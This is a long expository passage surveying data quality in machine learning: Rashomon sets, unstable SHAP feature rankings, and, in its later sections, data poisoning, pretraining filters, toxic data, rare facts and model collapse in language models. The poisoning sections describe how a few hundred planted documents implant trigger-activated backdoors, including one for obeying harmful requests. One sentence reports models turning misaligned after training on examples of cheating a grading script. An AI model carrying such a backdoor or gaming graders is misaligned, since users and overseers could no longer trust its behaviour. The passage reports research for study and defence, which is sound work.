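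Semenova and colleagues proved the first step for uniform noise and for some kinds of noise that vary with the features. For the second, they proved a bound on the gap between a model's true error $L(f)$ and its training error $\hat L(f)$. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every model that is nearly optimal on the whole data distribution:

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\;\le\;\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

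Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|R|$ is the number of nearly optimal models, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest loss variance among those models. With 1,000 examples, a million such models and $\delta=0.05$, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the bound on the gap from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. A higher bound does not prove that the gap itself grows, so this step also needs experiments. On four real datasets, the gap for trees of a fixed depth widened as label noise increased, and cross-validation then selected shallower trees.

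The variance appears in the bound only as $\sigma^2/n$ in the second term, so about 2.1 times as many examples would offset the added noise in that term. Noise should therefore favour simple models most when the dataset is small.

For the fourth step, the team proved that the Rashomon ratio falls as decision trees get deeper, provided that every leaf of every good tree is right clearly more often than wrong and that some features are too weak to produce a good tree on their own. The ratio also fell in calculations for 14 datasets as tree depth rose from one to seven, and for six datasets as the number of features in linear models rose from one to four. As with the lender's trees, the ratio falls because extra questions create many more bad trees than good ones.

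Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set directly. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25 percent of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 random draws at each noise level, and counted the good trees of depth four or less. On average, the number rose with noise. In most datasets, the good trees also disagreed with each other on more examples. The FICO data were an exception, probably because they were already very noisy.

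The argument has not been proved as a whole, because its steps rest on different assumptions and, as the team acknowledges, the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets depends mostly on experiments. Still, noise in tabular data seems to make simple models competitive, even though random wrong labels make networks that memorise them easier to attack.

### Where simple models fail

The argument does not hold when the outcome is deterministic but complicated. Suppose a label depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to ten independent, evenly split questions is odd. A decision tree that checks all ten answers is always right, but one that checks at most nine does no better than guessing. Noise alone does not make the smaller tree competitive. If a tenth of the labels were flipped at random, the full tree would be 90 percent accurate and the smaller one still 50 percent. The simple class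 must also be able to approximate the good complex models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) states this condition explicitly.

Neural networks dominate image recognition, which Rudin considers a deterministic problem because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin's example of a noisy problem is predicting manhole fires in New York from repair tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression on this problem. Power engineers could also see how the simpler model worked and point out problems in the data, which improved the predictions.

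Whether outcomes are noisy or deterministic also affects explanations of existing models. A simple model may predict loan defaults as well as a neural network does, yet approximate that network poorly. The network's outputs are a fixed and possibly complicated function of the inputs, so noise doesn't limit how closely a complex approximation can match them. For a noisy problem, it can therefore be better to train a readable model on the original outcomes than to explain a complex one afterwards.

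A poor result from one simple model does not prove that all simple models perform poorly. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree directly, and one found the seven-leaf FICO tree in 8.1 seconds.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A readable model shows exactly how it reached a decision, but the reason might differ in an equally accurate model. Rudin and colleagues measured how much four of the FICO models relied on each feature by shuffling that feature's values among applicants. The table shows how much this increased the loss.

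| Model | External risk score (%) | Credit inquiries in the last six months (%) | Share of revolving credit used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The most important feature in the logistic regression has no importance in the additive model. All four models have a test accuracy between 72 and 74 percent, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

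Many analysts rank features with SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. With $M$ features in total, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders of revealing the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. To rank features for the whole model, analysts average the absolute values of $\phi_i$ over many rows.

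These rankings can change when the same type of model is retrained. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs with different random seeds. The average overlap in the top five features was 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based methods, where 1 means the same five every time. For a basic neural network it was 0.38, or between two and three shared features. Correlations between the full rankings of different models were high, at 0.83 to 0.98, but mainly because the models agreed on which features hardly matter.

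### Why correlated features cannot be ranked reliably

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a feature ranking cannot have all three of these properties when features are correlated in a way that lets retraining reverse their order:

- Faithful: if a model relies more on one feature than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
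- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

To prove this, suppose one trained model relies more on income than on the ratio of debt to income, and another relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the ratio. The proof assistant Lean has checked this argument. SHAP rankings can be unstable even when every value is correct, because the models differ.

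Gradient boosting shows how such differences arise. It builds a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree may happen to use either one, which leaves little signal for the other to supply. In an idealised calculation by Caraker and colleagues, the favoured feature is $1/(1-r^2)$ times as important as the other, where $r$ is the correlation between them. This gives a factor of 10.3 at a correlation of 0.95, but the factor measured in experiments was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. The impossibility proof does not depend on this formula, which greatly exaggerates the effect.

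Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted models with different seeds on each. They called a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 unstable if more than 10 percent of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets, or 68 percent. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

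The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models often misses a pair that is only slightly unstable. But the test can also overstate instability. By the paper's figures, a pair that reverses in only 5 percent of models has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If each dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would cross it in 79 percent of datasets. Datasets with more features have more pairs, which may explain part of their higher rate. The survey is good evidence that reversals are common, but it does not show that most of the ranking is unstable in 68 percent of datasets.

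Correlated features swap places in the importance ranking only if they are also similarly important. In a dataset of breast tumours, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal average SHAP values, and they swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, three groups of features had correlations of 0.5 or more, but no pair was unstable. Age, for example, was three times as important as length of credit history.

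Unstable rankings can affect the reasons lenders give for refusing a loan. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2 percent would have received a different main reason from at least one model.

### Irrelevant columns, missing values and rare outcomes

Poor data can make rankings less stable even when accuracy stays high. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, studied networks that detect influenza infection from molecules in lung cells. Their dataset had only 60 samples but covered 4,896 proteins and 138 metabolites (small molecules). They added up to 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data and trained ten networks at each noise level.

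As the number of random columns grew, the SHAP rankings of the real features drifted further from the original ones. Networks of a fixed size still made nearly perfect predictions on test data, so test accuracy did not reveal the drift. The drift was smaller when the part of the network that handled proteins was larger. Rankings also varied between runs at the same noise level, and some molecules near the top in one run fell below the middle in another. With so few samples and so many features, many combinations of molecules can probably separate infected cells from healthy ones.

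*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial data in which the right answer is known. The 24 datasets each have 1,000 rows and two features, and in half of them only the first feature determines the label. In those datasets, a random forest, which averages many trees, should give the first feature all the importance. The table shows the share it received, measured by the forest's built-in importance score.

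| Correlation between the features | No labels flipped (%) | 25% of labels flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 61 | 63 |
| 1 | 49 | 49 |

Strong correlation distorted the importance scores far more than label noise did. With no labels flipped, the forest was 100 percent accurate at every correlation, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. At a correlation of 1, splitting the importance evenly is reasonable, because the data cannot show which feature determines the label. A single decision tree gave the first feature at least 97 percent of the importance in all eight cases. But when half the labels were flipped, which left nothing to predict, the tree gave it anywhere from 0 to 69 percent.

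Missing values and rare outcomes can also make feature rankings less stable. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues with 20 correlated pairs of features, removing 10 percent of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. In another simulation, 7 of 20 pairs were unstable when the two classes were equally common, and 19 when one class was three times as common as the other. Collecting complete records and more examples of the rare class should make rankings more stable.

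### What more data can fix

Some of the instability in feature rankings is sampling error, which shrinks as the training set grows. Suppose a linear regression has two features with true weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and both the features and the noise in the outcome have variance 1. If the features have correlation $r$, the difference between their estimated weights has variance $2/(n(1-r))$. The table gives the chance that a model trained on a new sample of $n$ rows ranks the two features in the wrong order.

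| Training rows | Correlation 0 (%) | Correlation 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1 | 6 |

More data helps rank two correlated features correctly if one is truly more important, but a correlation of 0.95 multiplies the number of rows needed by 20. If both weights are exactly 0.5, each feature ranks first half the time, however large the dataset.

Few experiments vary the size of a real dataset. *Classification of the Disposition of Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* trained a model on word features from hospital discharge summaries, using between 10 and 100 percent of a training set of 1,215 patients. With half the patients, the model had a 0.97 probability of scoring a random patient with the outcome above one without it, compared with 0.98 for the full set. But the top 30 features from different training sizes had only 10 in common. Correlation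 between features may explain some of this difference, because the model used LASSO, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others.

Results from retraining models on education data fit the same pattern. *Limited structural reliability in public educational prediction benchmarks* trained random forests on 100 random splits of each of three datasets and measured the standard deviation of each feature's importance as a percentage of its mean. This percentage ranged from 18 to 41 in the smallest dataset, which had 145 students, and was below 12 for the ten most important features in the Open University's much larger dataset. The datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of sample size. The splits also understate the variation between independent samples, because any two training sets shared about 80 percent of their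 rows.

SHAP also adds sampling error, because it estimates $f(S)$ from background rows. Caraker and colleagues kept one neural network fixed and changed only these rows. They found that 11 percent of feature pairs were unstable with 50 background rows, and 4 percent with 200. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, 87 percent were unstable. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that more background rows make SHAP more stable, and that rankings are least reliable for moderately important features.

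The number of rows explained also affects a SHAP feature ranking, and the number needed depends on the purpose. *φ-Table* (2025) found that 50 explained rows gave a stable overall ranking on its datasets, while *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that 50 rows of bike-rental data left the exact positions of some features uncertain. Explaining more rows with the same model cannot show whether a retrained model would rank the features differently.

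Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. If two features differ in average importance by $\Delta$, and the difference varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, keeping their order from reversing more than 5 percent of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. A difference one tenth of $\sigma$ would need 271 models. For the perimeter and area of breast tumours, averaging 25 models lowered the reversal rate only from 45 to 30 percent. The rate was zero with 50 models, but the team had trained only 50, so there was no other average to compare. If two features are equally important, averaging more models will not settle their order, and the analyst should report a tie.

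Averaging also makes the ranking describe what models trained on this data tend to use, rather than what any one model uses. This suits a researcher looking for important features, but a refused loan applicant needs to know which features the lender's model used, and the average may not reflect that.

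## Poisoned documents, filtered text and rare facts in language models

Large language models learn from more text than anyone could read. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Because anyone can publish on the web, pretraining text contains errors and abuse, and an attacker can add more. Developers might hope that a little bad text is harmless among so much ordinary text.

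### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a certain share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

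The poisoned documents were meant to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the model was supposed to write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it during pretraining without fine-tuning. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

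The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The training data therefore ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

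The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. A text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict, on average, as a random choice among 50 tokens at every step. At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. As a share of the training data for the smallest and largest models, that is

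$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\%, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

or one token in 29,000 and one in 620,000. The poison was almost 22 times as diluted in the largest model's data, yet the attack worked about equally well. A likely reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

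Smaller experiments gave the same result for other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1 or 5 percent of the data. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate. Further training on only clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

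A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Anthropic is unsure whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training. Attackers also face the practical obstacle of getting their documents into the dataset.

Fine-tuning can remove much of the effect of a different kind of poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with comments planted in public discussions to favour one of two named entities. When the comments made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.3 percent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on instructions cut this gap from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40 percent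 of its original size, and left less than 15 percent of the effect in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. With a hundredth as much poison, the gap in the smallest model was 3 points before fine-tuning. Data volume may offer more protection here because no trigger separates the planted opinions from ordinary text on the same subject.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make an attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael and kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers. Earlier research on subliminal learning had found that a model trained on such data can pick up a trait of the model that generated them if it starts as a copy of that model.

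A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B that trained only on these 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written, without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the copy gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. In runs with a total of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers to prompts that mentioned Michael peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all the lists were poisoned.

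The effect also occurs in image classifiers. The team took a small network that could already classify MNIST digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Afterwards, the network classified 9.8 percent of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7. The effect of adding clean data depended on which digits it contained. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this share to 60.5 percent, while adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2 percent.

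Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list) always occurs together with the trigger (the name), so the data do not show which of the two goes with German. The task is a much larger part of the input than the name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and training favours it. Ordinary conversation does not involve number lists, so the German never appears there. Clean lists without the name show that the task does not go with German, which leaves only the name. The share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

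$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $c$ is much larger. The team used $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, $L$ is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

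The term $c/n_p$ means no amount of clean data can make up for too little poison. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. Training on unrelated instructions instead of the clean lists produced no German, as the formula predicts. But the formula does not explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

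The team found a weaker version of the effect with examples of cheating on a grading script. When tested with the prompt that had accompanied the cheating, models gave misaligned responses 15.7 percent of the time if the training data also included honest answers under a different prompt, compared with 6.7 percent if it did not. All the language experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so the effect might not occur in pretraining. Screening can still miss harmful training data, because examples that seem harmless on their own can have a different effect when combined with others.

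### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

More data does not reliably neutralise bad text, so developers may try to remove it. Removal matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can fine-tune such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning usually undo that training because the knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start, using biology knowledge as a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

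Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. The second stage uses a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove. The whole process takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

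The team pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed every document flagged by the list of terms. For another, they also used the classifier in the final phase of pretraining, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. According to the classifier, almost half of the documents that the list alone would remove are therefore acceptable.

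On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46 percent accuracy, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

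The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

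This resistance is large compared with that of other methods but modest in absolute terms, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. The filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so filtering does little against a user who can supply the relevant papers. Whether filtering reduces general ability is also uncertain, because standard benchmarks could miss the effect of removing one document in twelve.

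A more precise filter could reduce that drawback. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies the removal of individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents and removing whole documents discards too much. According to *DETER* (2026), token filtering gives a better balance between knowledge removed and knowledge kept, and tolerates some wrong labels if pretraining is long enough. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that, among models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, the token filtering also lowered performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models.

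Another approach keeps the unwanted text but steers what the model learns from it into a particular set of parameters, which the developer later erases. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. For any given loss of other knowledge, the approach removed more knowledge of biology than either of two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

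### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Filtering out offensive text can have the opposite of the intended effect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They also trained versions on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. These posts made up 5 to 25 percent of the total.

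The team tried several ways to make each model less toxic, including prompting it to answer respectfully. They also tried steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with toxic text and shifts the activity away from it as the model generates text. They also used supervised fine-tuning on good answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The table shows toxicity on prompts from the Toxigen test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary text, where a higher loss means worse general ability.

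| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan data made the model more toxic without correction but less toxic with every correction method, though only very slightly with supervised fine-tuning. The fairest comparison is between corrections that reduce general ability by similar amounts. Weakly steering the model trained with 4chan data led to lower toxicity than strongly steering the model trained on clean data, and harmed predictions of ordinary text much less. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan data made up 10 percent of the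 training data, and it rose again at higher shares.

Li and colleagues explain this with superposition, which makes the directions of different features overlap. They measure how entangled feature $i$ is by its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with a useful feature, shifting the activity by one unit against toxicity also shifts it by 0.8 units along that feature, which damages unrelated abilities. In a toy network with 12 features in four dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare features reduced the difference.

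The evidence from the real models is less direct. The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. The classifiers averaged only about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25 percent 4chan data. However, the improvement was concentrated among the most accurate heads, and steering uses only the 30 best. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that lower entanglement caused the better results.

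The success of *Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with this finding. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge differently from tendencies. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and those facts come from a small part of the training text. But it can be rude without such facts or much exposure to abuse, and examples of abuse may help later training to suppress rudeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly, because the two used different models, data and evaluations.

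### Facts that few documents mention

Removing documents can keep a model ignorant of a subject, and a shortage of documents should have a similar effect. To test this, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count across several datasets and model sizes, and further experiments indicated that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer such questions well. Letting a model look up documents reduced its dependence on what it had memorised.

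*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on common facts but differed clearly on rare ones, so a test of common facts can hide the difference. A model may still fail to learn a fact that appears often. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model gained and lost between checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. The model forgot 5.2 percent of the facts that appeared in 1,000 or more passages during the interval, and learned 8 percent of those that appeared in ten or fewer.

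The broadest recent comparison covers 38 models, including several from 2026. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. Larger models gave better references, and nearly all the models did better on topics with more publications. For 16 models with known sizes, the team fitted this formula:

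$$\text{quality} = \sigma\big(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19\big)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For a topic with 100 publications, the formula gives 0.18 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.40 for one with 405 billion. With 100,000 publications, the scores are 0.46 and 0.72. The larger model's score on the rare topic would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 if the topic had about eight times as many publications.

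The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation in scores. Its main weakness is that Smith and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so the number of publications is only a proxy for how often a topic appears there. They also could not vary a topic's frequency while keeping everything else the same.

The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has only 32 publications. According to the formula's published constants, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, although Smith and colleagues estimate about 50 trillion. Both estimates apply the formula to models far larger than those it was based on. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores and the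 number of publications was only 0.02, so comparing the two extremes exaggerates how much rarity matters for this model. Its average score was 0.85, which suggests it had learned most of the topics well enough for frequency to make little difference.

Smaller models fail more obviously. Qwen3-8B produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in every topic. The real papers that smaller models recall are also more famous, with a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly conclude that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge.

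### Training on text that models have written

Rare facts could become rarer as more of the web's text comes from language models. If each new model trains on the previous one's output, the results can deteriorate with each generation, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 training documents. A model learns it and generates 1,000 new documents, each with a one in 1,000 chance of containing the fact. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains it, in which case a model trained only on the new documents cannot learn it. If each new model trains only on the previous model's documents, the chance that the fact has disappeared after ten generations is about 84 percent, compared with about 18 percent for a fact that started in ten documents. A fact that started in 100 documents almost certainly survives all ten generations.

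Real models can lose rare content faster than this, because developers often set them to favour likely words. The rarest content then disappears altogether instead of becoming slightly less common, as *SynthSentry* (2026) notes. Language models can stay fluent while their facts become unreliable, so the loss is hard to notice from the writing. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the same process for a bell curve. If each generation fits a new curve to samples from the last one, the spread eventually shrinks to zero.

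These examples assume that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares this with adding the output to the original data, using linear regression as a simple case. Let $v$ be the error of the first model, which trains on real data. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount, so the error after $n$ generations is $nv$. If developers keep all the earlier data, the newest batch makes up only $1/n$ of the total, and the error becomes

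$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

After ten generations, the error is $10v$ with replacement and $1.55v$ with accumulation. In the document example, accumulation also keeps the original document in the dataset, so the fact can never disappear completely.

Some researchers doubt that this solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that the share of real data must stay high enough to keep training stable. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. In the regression example, keeping the original data stops the error from growing without limit, but the error is still up to 65 percent higher than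 with real data alone.

The generated images that improved robustness on CIFAR-10 did not have this problem, because their generator had trained directly on real photographs. Developers of language models have less control over their data, since they cannot always tell which web pages a model wrote. They can keep their older text, but that preserves only the facts already in it. Models need a steady supply of new human text to learn rare facts that people write about later. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse.
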